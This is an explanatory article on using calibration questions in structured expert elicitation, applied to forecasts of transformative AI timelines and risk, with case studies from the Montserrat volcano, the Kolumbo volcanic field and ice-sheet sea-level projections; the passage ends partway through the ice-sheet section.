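# Calibration questions for expert elicitation on transformative AI timelines and risk

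## How calibration questions score and weight experts

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for numerical judgements, usually probabilities, about quantities that nobody can yet measure. Governments and companies use it when they must make decisions before the data exist, for example to estimate how far a toxic plume would spread, how much an ice sheet will raise sea level, or how likely a volcano is to erupt soon. The simplest way to use the answers is to average them. Some elicitations also test the experts with seed questions, which many authors call calibration questions. The analyst knows the true answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not. The analyst scores each expert on the seed questions and gives high scorers more weight when combining answers to the target questions, which are the ones the study is meant to answer.

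The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology and two colleagues proposed in 1988 and Cooke set out in full in a 1991 book. It addresses a problem that arose in nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor risk together with the experts' raw estimates, which were very far apart. Cooke recalls in *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, that this raised the questions of how to combine and validate such judgements. Forecasts of advanced AI raise the same questions, which are harder to answer because nothing like the forecast events has ever happened.

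### Why an analyst would test experts first

Weighting experts by reputation instead of test performance works badly. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, review several attempts to do this. When the members of six panels rated one another, the ratings followed years of experience and publication records but were unrelated to how well the experts judged unknown quantities. Weights based on citations could produce combined judgements of very poor statistical quality.

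An analyst cannot assume that a specialist is good with probabilities. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix that draws on Cooke's courses, covers 530 experts from 49 studies between 2006 and 2019. Only 140 of them gave probabilities that would pass a conventional statistical test at the 5% level. Most of the studies had one or two experts who passed, but an analyst cannot identify them from a list of publications.

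Cooke also has a more political reason for testing experts. Standard decision theory treats all coherent sets of probabilities as equally rational, so a government has no grounds for preferring one expert to another, and interested parties can pick whichever expert suits them. Cooke proposes that everyone commit to the scoring method in advance. Afterwards, nobody has to adopt the combined result as a personal belief, but anyone who rejects it has to show what was wrong with the method. This is attractive in a field where some experts work for AI companies and others campaign against them, provided the parties accept the seed questions as a fair test.

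### What the questions about AI look like

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has used the term "transformative AI" since 2016 for AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, concedes that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that some advances might qualify, such as AI that outperforms humans in a wide array of jobs, but that it is far from obvious what would make such an advance count as another industrial revolution.

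Target questions about transformative AI mainly ask for either the year by which it will exist or the probability that advanced AI leads to a catastrophe, such as human extinction. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from a project that tried to map the disagreements among AI safety researchers, illustrates how widely views on the date can differ. One person may hold with 50% confidence that superintelligence will exist by 2030, while another is 90% sure that it will not exist before 2050. The post also explains that the usual tools fit poorly because AI safety mostly lacks the concrete questions and early answers that many other elicitations have. If two respondents mean different things by "high-level machine intelligence", their dates refer to different events and so don't show a disagreement.

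Experts disagree about how far off the targets are. Many have placed them decades away, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the first milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Both milestones concern AI's capabilities, and the economy might take years to change after AI reached them, so a 2027 forecast for the first is not automatically a 2027 forecast for transformative AI.

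Their forecast is also conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, the manual that standardised the classical model for the European Commission, insist that uncertainty is always conditional on something. They add that experts who have to guess the background conditions will guess differently, which adds noise to the results. An AI question that does not specify government policy mixes a forecast about technology with one about politics. Colson and Cooke relay a stronger warning from the risk analyst Granger Morgan that there may be no predictive expertise to elicit when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

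In *Expert judgement*, Goossens and Cooke give a rule for deciding whether a problem suits the method. There must be theories and measurements that bear on the quantity, even though nobody can measure the quantity itself. The toxicity of a substance in humans qualifies because toxicologists have measured it in other species, and the spread of a plume 50 km from its source qualifies because somebody can measure it at 1 km, but the existence of God does not qualify. AI timelines probably do, since researchers measure AI systems constantly. The case is weaker for the probability of catastrophe, because it is hard to say which existing measurement bears on it in the way that the plume's spread at 1 km bears on its spread at 50 km.

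### From three quantiles to a calibration score

Each expert answers every question, seed or target, with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first number, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 5% chance that it lies above the third. For example, an expert might give 2028, 2036 and 2070 for the arrival of some AI milestone.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and the expert has in effect given these bins, from lowest to highest, the probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The answer to a single question is weak evidence about whether p was right, so the analyst needs a set of questions. For example, in August 2026 even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.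 That November, Lifland and colleagues used figures from the evaluator METR to estimate the factor at 1.7. If that estimate is correct, the outcome landed in the top bin, but this would also happen to a perfectly calibrated forecaster on about one question in twenty.

With N seed questions, the analyst counts how many true values fell into each bin and divides by N. This gives a second list, s, of observed proportions. If the expert's probabilities are right, s should come close to p. The measure of the distance between them is the relative information:

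I(s;p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin contributes zero. The sum is zero when the two lists match and grows as they move apart. Cooke multiplies it by 2N because the behaviour of 2N·I(s;p) under pure chance is well known. For an expert whose probabilities are right, and for a large number of independent seeds, it follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. (There are three because the four proportions must add up to one, so any three of them fix the fourth.) The calibration score is the p-value of this test:

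calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least as large as 2N·I(s;p)

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would look at least this bad by chance. A score near 1 means the expert's record fits the stated probabilities well, while a score near 0 means chance is a poor explanation for the misses. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a simpler calculation. A well-calibrated expert who answers ten questions should expect about one true value to fall outside the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile. Three or more would fall outside by chance about 7% of the time, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time.

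### A worked example with ten seeds

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. All ten true values fall inside the expert's stated ranges, five below the median and five above, so the bin counts are (0,5,5,0) and s is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Then 2N·I(s;p) is 20 × (0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)), or about 2.1, and the calibration score is about 0.55.

The second expert has counts of (3,2,2,3). Six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only one, so the ranges were much too narrow, which is typical of overconfidence. The two outer bins contribute 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) and the two inner ones 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45). Twenty times the total is about 15.0, which gives a score of about 0.0018. The table includes three other records for comparison.

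| Bin counts | 2N·I(s;p) | Calibration score | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,4,4,1) | 0.9 | 0.83 | Best possible with ten seeds |
| (0,5,5,0) | 2.1 | 0.55 | Every true value inside the stated range |
| (1,6,2,1) | 3.0 | 0.39 | Truth more often below the median than above |
| (3,2,2,3) | 15.0 | 0.0018 | Ranges too narrow |
| (0,1,4,5) | 19.1 | 0.0003 | Truth repeatedly higher than expected |

Nobody can score 1 with fewer than twenty seeds, because ten true values, for example, cannot split into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Differences near the top of the table also mean less than they seem to. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) construct two experts who give identical answers except for four medians. The second expert's four medians equal the true values, but the rule for sorting answers into bins counts an exact hit as falling below the median, so this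 expert scores 0.39 and the first scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should treat scores above about 0.05 as roughly equivalent, especially because with only ten seeds the statistic is still quite far from a true chi-squared distribution. The weights nevertheless use the raw scores, so other things being equal, the first expert would get about twice the influence of the second.

The last row of the table is the main concern for AI. It could describe an expert who expected slower progress than occurred and whose ten seeds all concerned AI systems' test scores. The misses may all reflect a single error about the general pace of progress, but the formula treats them as ten separate errors because it assumes independent seeds. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that seeds with a common cause make even well-calibrated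 experts score too low.

### Information, weights and the combined forecast

An expert who gives enormous ranges can be well calibrated but nearly useless, so the classical model adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles (and the true value, if known) and extends it by 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that interval. If pᵢ is the probability in each of the expert's four bins and rᵢ is the share of the interval that the bin takes up, the information score for the question is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). The expert's overall information score is the average across questions.

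For a percentage, with a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores about 0.55. The score depends on more than width, so answers of 15, 17 and 75 also earn about 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. It also depends on the other panellists, since one extreme answer widens the interval used to score everybody. This matters for AI timelines, where one expert's 95% quantile may be 2035 and another's may be centuries away.

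An expert's weight is then proportional to the product of the two scores, with a cut-off:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cut-off; otherwise zero

Calibration affects the product far more than information does. Cooke and Goossens report that in a typical panel, calibration scores spread over four orders of magnitude, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three. An expert therefore cannot make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. In the example above, even if the overconfident expert's information score were three times the cautious expert's, the cautious expert would still get about 99% of the weight.

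The cut-off is meant to keep experts honest, because some scoring rules reward exaggeration. If an analyst scored experts by the probability they had given to whatever happened, an expert who thought one outcome likelier than the rest would maximise their expected score by claiming to be certain of it. Cooke proved that, with a cut-off, experts maximise their expected weight over a long run of questions only by stating what they really believe. The proof does not fix the level of the cut-off, so the analyst tries each possible level, works out the combined distribution it produces, scores that combination on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keeps the level that scores best. In fifteen of the thirty-three studies that Colson and Cooke examined, this procedure gave all the weight to one expert.

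Last, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions for each target. Suppose the cautious expert gives a 20% chance that some AI milestone arrives by the end of 2030 and the overconfident one gives 90%. With equal weighting, the combined chance is 55%. With performance weighting, based on ten questions about other things, it is about 21%, or 34 percentage points lower.

The catastrophe question fits this method less well. An expert can give three quantiles for a date, which is a continuous quantity (though one who thinks transformative AI may never come will struggle with the 95% quantile), but only a single probability for whether a catastrophe happens. Cooke proposed a version of the model for such events, but Hanea and Nane note that it has had few applications, uses a different calibration score and needs many more seeds. They also advise against mixing the two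 kinds of question in one study. An analyst could recast the question as a quantity, such as the number of deaths that AI causes by some date. But an expert who thinks catastrophe unlikely might then put all three quantiles close to zero, and the part of the distribution that matters would lie above the 95% quantile, where the method collects no detail.

### Choosing the seed questions

Almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, have known answers but make poor seeds, because experts do no better on them than anyone else and their scores do not predict how they perform in their own field. Cooke and Goossens describe an experiment that compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers were better calibrated and more informative on technical items, but the two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge. *Elicitation in the Classical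 Model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines seeds as items from the experts' own field.

Within that limit, seeds differ in two ways. A domain seed comes from the same subject as the targets and an adjacent seed from a related one. A prediction concerns something whose outcome is still to come, a retrodiction something that has already happened. Hanea and Nane rank the combinations:

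| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

Hanea and Nane's example of a domain prediction is a question put to experts in November 2019 about the share of unvaccinated children in Europe from 2015 to 2018. The official figures were due that December, and the target question was about the same share in 2030. Although the vaccinations were already in the past, Hanea and Nane count the question as a prediction because the figures were not yet public. A confidential report on past salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces could supply domain retrodictions for a study of future outbreaks in the same provinces. For a study of a parasite's effect on an oyster species for which nobody had data, the analysts used adjacent seeds about the same parasite in another oyster and another parasite in the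 same oyster.

Domain predictions are the preferred calibration questions because nobody can remember or look up an answer that does not exist yet. They therefore test judgement under uncertainty, which the target questions also require, and experts can answer them at home without supervision. Experts may also not notice that a prediction is a calibration question, whereas they often recognise a retrodiction as a test. Calibration questions should also have the same format as the target questions. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one kind of judgement to transfer to another, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together.

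A study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes used the preferred arrangement. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions about quantities in 2006, such as the commercial fish catch and days of sport fishing, before US agencies had published the figures. The forty-one target questions included the same quantities for 2025. All nine experts had strong professional credentials, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

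Researchers disagree about how many seeds are enough. Cooke's 1991 book recommended eight to ten, the 1999 guide gives 10 to 30 as typical, and most of the thirty-three studies in Colson and Cooke's review used ten. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a study with up to 35 targets and a workshop of a day or more, but acknowledge that the number comes from experience. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite the critics Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who argue that ten seeds cannot establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The classical model does not require such fine distinctions, because its weights depend mostly on gaps of several orders of magnitude, which ten seeds can reveal. The argument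 does count against any attempt to rank the better experts among themselves.

### The assumption underneath

Performance weighting assumes that seed and target questions draw on the same skill, so experts who do well on the seeds will also do well on the targets. No formula in the classical model tests this assumption, because the calibration score measures performance only on the seeds. Cooke and colleagues have found that performance weighting usually beats equal weighting on seed questions held back from the scoring, but this does not directly test performance on the targets.

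Weighting experts by their calibration scores looks safest when the seed and target questions concern the same quantity a few years apart, as with the fish catch in the Great Lakes. It gets riskier as the time between them grows. Cooke and Goossens describe a six-year record of Dutch weather forecasters, who predicted rain, visibility and wind for successive six-hour periods. The forecasters were much better calibrated up to twelve hours ahead than beyond that, and their models were better over the shorter range. A high score at short range did not guarantee a high score for the following day.

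In an AI elicitation, seed questions differ from target questions in both timing and subject. Seeds must have answers within months and may concern something like next quarter's test results, while targets may be decades away and concern the fate of a civilisation. The gap in timing depends on when transformative AI arrives, which is what the experts disagree about. If the AI Futures Project is right, some milestones will arrive soon enough to serve as seeds, but by then forecasts of them would have little use.

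## The Montserrat volcano: repeated elicitation over months

Volcanologists find out fairly soon whether their forecasts were accurate, because governments mostly ask them about the coming months. In 1995, scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began using the classical model to combine their forecasts, and from the end of 1997 a standing panel did so about twice a year. In *Risk assessment case history*, Aspinall and Wadge (2015) think this series of assessments must be unique in volcanology. The series is a useful comparison for AI because the same group faced many short-range questions whose outcomes are now known, and one long-range question that is still open.

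### From Guadeloupe to a formal procedure

In 1976 a volcano on Guadeloupe, a French island near Montserrat, began to shake and vent steam. Sparks and Aspinall recount in *Volcanic Activity* that scientists disagreed in public about what this meant. One group, led by the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff, judged that no major eruption was coming. Others thought one was possible and would endanger more than 70,000 people, so they advised an evacuation. The authorities remembered the 1902 eruption on Martinique, which had killed as many as 29,000 people, and followed the advice to evacuate. The evacuation lasted three months and cost several hundred million dollars, and magma never reached the surface.

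*Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) reports that critics then attacked the volcanologists, who also turned on one another, and that the discipline lost credibility. Tazieff looked right afterwards, but advising evacuation could have been sensible even if the chance of a major eruption was only 20%. Sparks and Aspinall think the cautious group better understood how little anyone knew.

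At a meeting in Rome in 1993, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists use the classical model in future crises. Two years later, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after about 400 years of dormancy. About 12,000 people lived on the island, and the volcano covered a third of it. Over the following years, its eruptions destroyed the main town, Plymouth. In June 1997, a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash) killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone.

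### Seeds written in a hurry

The scientists held their first elicitations in August and September 1995, using a small set of seed questions they had written in the first weeks of the crisis. Aspinall explains that the seeds were meant to test people's reasoning about volcanic hazards more than their scholarship. One question was what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide, and another was the approximate published cost of a well-known evacuation.

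Both of these seed questions are retrodictions, and neither concerns Montserrat, so they come close to what Hanea and Nane call a last resort. The emergency only partly explains the choice. Once the instruments were running, the analysts could have asked how many earthquakes there would be in the next week and had the answers when it ended, but they kept using the first set. More than seventy scientists and technicians worked on the monitoring over the next decade, and nearly all of them were scored on that first set.

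Their scores were so far apart that the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall reduced this gap by lowering the "power" of the calibration test, which means multiplying 2N·I(s;p) by a fraction before calculating the p-value. This treats the seed set as though it contained fewer questions. At half power the ratio fell to 174 to 1, and at one-third power to 27 to 1. In the earlier example with ten seeds, using one-third power would reduce the ratio of the cautious expert's calibration score to the overconfident expert's from about 300 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

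Aspinall says one reason for doing this is that the people who commission a study find the milder weights easier to accept. Milder weights also make the combined forecast less precise, because experts with extreme views regain some influence, although Aspinall sees merit in showing the full extent of the disagreement. Theory does not determine the right setting, and the choice can affect whether one expert dominates the result. In a field as contentious as AI, the analyst would therefore need to fix it before seeing anyone's scores.

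### From scenarios to risk figures

The early rounds were informal by later standards. In March 1997, after meetings in Bristol and on the island, five scientists in the UK and ten staff at the Montserrat Volcano Observatory took part in an elicitation. In its report to the two governments, *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997), the observatory called the method "experimental" and said the results were only part of what the chief scientist used to advise the authorities. A Risk Assessment Panel began work in December 1997. A Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the UK government took over in 2003 and usually met every six months. The observatory continued to handle day-to-day warnings.

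Committee members studied the observatory's latest data, the histories of similar volcanoes and computer models of the hazards. They then estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios, usually for the next twelve months, including an explosion, a sideways blast, and a large collapse of the lava dome, the mound of stiff lava that builds up over the vent. Each member gave a median and a range for each probability, and the classical model combined the answers. In a typical question from Aspinall (2013), *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, members estimated the probability that the first significant development of the next year would be the return of flowing lava. The combined answer was 34.1%, with a range from 6.3% to 66.1%. All these forecasts depended on the volcano staying in its current state, so the committee had to revise them after any significant event.

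The probabilities went into an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is one way that events could unfold and has a probability conditional on the branches before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 30% chance that the dome starts growing again, a 20% chance that it then collapses, and a 25% chance that the resulting flow heads towards houses. Multiplying the three gives a 1.5% chance for the whole sequence. The analysts simulated such sequences many times, drawing each probability from the experts' combined range and using census data to estimate how many people would be in the way.

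The results took two main forms. One was a curve showing the probability of at least one death, at least ten, and so on. The analysts could redraw it for a larger evacuation zone to show how much risk the extra evacuation would remove. The other was the yearly risk of death for a resident of each area, expressed as odds such as 1 in 1,000 and compared with familiar risks. The method stayed the same from 1997 so that officials could compare one assessment with the next. Aspinall and Wadge could trace few, if any, changes in the zone boundaries to specific advice from the committee, although most were in line with it. The volcano had killed nobody from June 1997 to the time they wrote.

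### How the forecasts compared with events

Because the usual calibration score does not apply to yes-or-no scenarios, the scientists borrowed a measure from weather forecasting, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the forecasts. The Brier skill score compares this with the score of a reference forecast:

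Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts ÷ Brier score of the reference)

A positive score means the experts did better than the reference. Aspinall's tally covers 110 forecasts, of which 84 (76%) had positive scores. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 61 had positive scores, which is 81%, not the 83% that Aspinall and Wadge give. Scores were also positive for 23 of the other 35 forecasts (66%).

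These figures are encouraging, but how much so depends on the reference forecast, which Aspinall and Wadge describe only as "uninformed". If it gave every scenario a 50% chance, it would be easy to beat on rare events. An expert who gave a 10% chance to something that did not happen would have a Brier score of 0.01 against the reference's 0.25, and could achieve this just by knowing that big collapses are uncommon. Aspinall also attributes some of the failures on life-threatening scenarios to caution. That caution may have served the islanders well, but it means that some of the probabilities were higher than the evidence justified. Caution could also inflate forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

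The tally also does not compare performance weighting with equal weighting, which is the comparison that matters most for calibration questions. It only compares the committee's forecasts with a reference. It is therefore decent evidence that a panel of specialists can forecast a volcano a year ahead, but it cannot show that the seed questions written in 1995 improved the forecasts.

An earlier episode shows the limits of close monitoring. The first assessments put the chance of a significant explosive eruption at 10%, and one happened on 17 September 1996. One such eruption does not discredit the forecast, but the observatory acknowledged that its scientists had not realised at the time that an explosive eruption was building.

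### Whether the eruption had ended

In March 1997 the experts had also estimated how long the eruption would last. Their mean estimate was 2.4 years, and the upper end of their range was about 50 years. The observatory warned readers not to take the mean literally as a prediction. Wadge, Voight and colleagues, in *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, count five phases of lava extrusion, the last of which ended in February 2010, almost 13 years after the estimate.

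The committee used three measurable criteria to decide whether a pause meant the eruption was over. All three had to be met at the same time for at least a year. There could be no low-frequency earthquakes of the kind that moving magma causes, sulphur dioxide emissions had to average less than 50 tonnes a day, and there could be no ground deformation that might reflect pressure building at depth. Twelve years after the last lava, Discover MNI's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022) reported emissions of about 400 tonnes a day and continuing inflation of the island, so by these criteria the eruption had not ended.

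In October 2013 ten experts from the observatory and the committee tried a longer-term forecast of when the volcano would next erupt, described in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations* (Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues, 2017). The experts judged the parts of the problem separately, and a Bayesian network, which links causes to observations through conditional probabilities, combined their answers. The network first produced a forecast from the volcano's long-term behaviour, then updated it with the current monitoring data.

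| Next eruption | Before monitoring data | After monitoring data |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 38% | 32% |
| 1 to 5 years | 38% | 35% |
| 5 to 30 years | 15% | 20% |
| After 30 years or more | 9% | 13% |

The final forecast put the chance of an eruption within five years at 67%. No eruption occurred, and the committee's 29th report still described a prolonged pause, according to ZJB Radio's *Scientific Advisory Committee (SAC) Report Highlights Possibility of Controlled Access*. The forecast was not badly wrong, since it implied a one-in-three chance of no eruption.

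The experts interpreted the volcano's current behaviour in similar ways, but their uncertainty came from disagreement about its long-term pattern. Eruptions and pauses last about equally long in a "persistent" pattern, while the pauses are vastly longer in an "episodic" one. The experts' forecasts were much alike when Sheldrake and colleagues told them to assume a persistent pattern, but widely scattered when they were told to assume an episodic one. On one question about the episodic pattern, nine of the ten gave broad ranges centred on 50%. Sheldrake and colleagues suspect that the experts may not have had a clear idea of what "episodic" meant. The team discussed some of the incoherent results with them and asked again, but on several questions the answers moved in both directions and came no closer together.

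### Seed questions for Kolumbo

Volcanologists with more time have written better seeds. In 2023 fifteen specialists met on Santorini and in Pisa to assess Kolumbo, an underwater volcano near Santorini that erupted in 1650. Bevilacqua, de’ Michieli Vitturi and colleagues (2025), in *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece*, report that they answered 64 target questions. The seeds appear in *Questionnaires adopted in the Kolumbo elicitation*, by Bevilacqua, de’Michieli Vitturi and colleagues. There were twenty, of which the team excluded one as ambiguous. Three of them asked:

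- "What percentage of documented volcanic tsunamis are attributed directly to submarine volcanic eruptions"
- "What is the typical measured SO2 gas flux from Stromboli, in tonnes / day?"
- For the 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai in the Pacific, "what was the reported tsunami run-up height on Mango Island", 75 km away?

Each of these seed questions has a published numerical answer and concerns something that also matters for the target questions, which include tsunamis and gas clouds. Other seeds were about Kolumbo itself, such as the number of earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more within 30 km of it between 1910 and 2010. Several included a related fact to reason from. In one, experts were told that an average of 15 volcanoes a year were reported as erupting between 1800 and 1810, and had to estimate the figure two centuries later. An expert who did not remember the number could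 still get close by considering how much reporting had improved.

Weighting experts by performance and weighting them equally gave similar results on most targets. Bevilacqua, de’Michieli Vitturi and colleagues describe a few exceptions in *Extended commentary of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation*. For the length of the next eruption, equal weighting favoured about 10 days and performance weighting about 100. For the chance of a carbon dioxide release during unrest without an eruption, the medians were 6.7% and 16.9%.

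A question about the gas released in 1650 allowed a rare check on which weighting did better. Chemistry implies that carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide should have made up nearly 99% of the gas other than steam. Equal weighting gave a combined share of 96%, and performance weighting gave about 82%. Bevilacqua and colleagues suspect that some experts, especially those with high weights, misunderstood the question. If so, experts who scored well on the seed questions still misread a target question, and performance weighting magnified their mistake.

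The Kolumbo target most like an AI forecast was the probability of an eruption in the next 30 years. *Future eruptions of the Kolumbo volcanic field* (Francalanci and Mastroianni, 2025) gives a median of 0.75%, with a 90% interval from a nearly negligible 0.4% to 14%, or about one in seven. Nineteen well-made seed questions could not narrow the interval further because the experts had little evidence to judge from.

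### How experts responded to the procedure

The wording of questions caused trouble at Kolumbo too. The experts gave a chance of less than one in five to one description of a carbon dioxide flow and about one in two to another that logically meant almost the same thing. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, found that this kind of inconsistency is common. They surveyed scientists at observatories around the world about the volcanoes those scientists worked on. The survey asked for the chance of a major eruption within 3, 30 and 300 years. It also asked within how many years an eruption was certain, and within how many it was at least as likely as not. A scientist who was certain of an eruption within 100 years but gave it a one-in-two chance within 300 would contradict themselves. About 71% of respondents were inconsistent in some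 way, and some were uncomfortable giving any number.

The survey took place outside any crisis and tested individual judgement, without the discussion included in a formal elicitation. Aspinall nevertheless reports similar unease among volcanologists, many of whom were unfamiliar with subjective probability and reluctant to try new techniques in an emergency. Aspinall also concedes that scoring experts is harder to justify in volcanology than in a field like meteorology.

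Aspinall responds that inconsistent results are useful because they reveal where people have misread a question or are relying on different experience. The procedure also included the views of local technicians and junior scientists, whom a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored. Because members answered semi-confidentially, they could say what they believed about life-and-death matters without defending it in front of politicians or the press. Aspinall reports that all the volcanologists involved received the method favourably, though he was also its promoter. Aspinall and Wadge call the process stimulating but burdensome, and the burden is one reason for the limit on the number of scenarios.

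In 2013 Aspinall listed some open problems, including whether the analyst or the client should choose the seed questions, and whether experts give narrower ranges for target questions than for seed questions. If they do, a good calibration score is falsely reassuring, because it comes from questions on which the experts were more careful.

### What an AI elicitation can borrow

The standing panel is the easiest part to copy. An AI panel that answered twenty one-year questions annually would have a hundred results after five years, about as many as the Montserrat tally. It would need to keep its wording and method fixed so that a change in the forecast reflected a change in the experts' views. It could hold an extra round after a major event, such as the release of a much stronger model. It could also improve on Montserrat by asking for quantities as well as yes-or-no probabilities. Each year's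 answers could then serve as domain predictions for calculating the next year's weights, so the panel would not have to rely for a decade on a hurried set of retrodictions.

The volcanologists' evidence is harder to reproduce for AI. They could compare Soufrière Hills with other volcanoes that build lava domes, and in 1997 the observatory could cite an average duration of about four years for such eruptions. The transition to transformative AI has no such precedents. Earthquakes, gas and ground movement are also physical effects of magma, though scientists often struggle to interpret them. No comparable theory connects an AI system's test score to the transformation of an economy or to a catastrophe. Unlike a forecast of an eruption, an AI forecast may also affect the outcome, because governments and companies can respond to a warning by changing what they build.

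AI experts also face a version of the question that divided the Montserrat panel in 2013. Much of their disagreement about timelines is over whether recent progress will continue or is a burst that will be followed by a long pause. The volcanologists had eighteen years of data on a single mountain and still could not agree on what a burst followed by a long pause would look like. One-year questions would have shown which of them read the instruments well, but they already largely agreed on how to read them.

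## Ice sheets and sea level: targets eighty years away

The Montserrat panel mostly forecast the coming year, but glaciologists have used the classical model to forecast how much ice Greenland and Antarctica will lose as the climate warms, and what that will do to sea level in 2100 and beyond. Most of them will never learn how accurate they were. This is the closest precedent for calibrating experts on transformative AI, since the targets are decades away and the worst outcomes depend on events that no scientist has observed. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, surveyed thirteen experts. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, brought twenty-two together in workshops and used four times as many seed questions.

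### Why the models were not enough

Greenland and Antarctica hold about 99.5% of the world's glacier ice, enough to raise the sea by some 65 metres. They gain ice from snowfall and lose it when the surface melts and runs off, or when glaciers carry it into the ocean. Surface melting follows air temperature fairly closely. Glacier flow is harder to predict because it depends on ocean temperatures, on the floating ice shelves that hold the glaciers back, and on how slippery the ground is beneath the glaciers.

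During the 1990s, satellites recorded rapid changes in Greenland and West Antarctica that the models of the time did not reproduce, as Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) recount in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) left such changes in ice flow out of the sea-level projections in its 2007 report. Models have improved since, but few can reproduce the observations, and the estimates for Antarctica leave it unclear whether the ice sheet has recently been raising or lowering sea level. When the 2018 workshops met, the satellite record was only about 25 years long, too short to separate a trend from natural fluctuation.

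The biggest uncertainty is whether parts of the ice could become unstable. *Ice sheet and climate processes driving the uncertainty in projections*, the supplement by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues to the 2022 paper, describes two ways this might happen in Antarctica. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level that gets deeper inland. Once the edge of the grounded ice starts to retreat down this slope, it may keep retreating rapidly, which glaciologists call marine ice sheet instability. The other hypothesis, marine ice cliff instability, begins with meltwater breaking up the floating ice shelves. This leaves ice cliffs that collapse if they are taller than a critical height.

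### Four seeds in 2013

Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 leading experts. Fourteen answered a survey in 2010, and thirteen of them answered it again in 2012. The experts gave quantiles for how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100. The analysts converted these rates into a total rise for 2010 to 2100, with a median of 29 cm and a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. The overall results of the two rounds were very similar, although the upper limit for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year.

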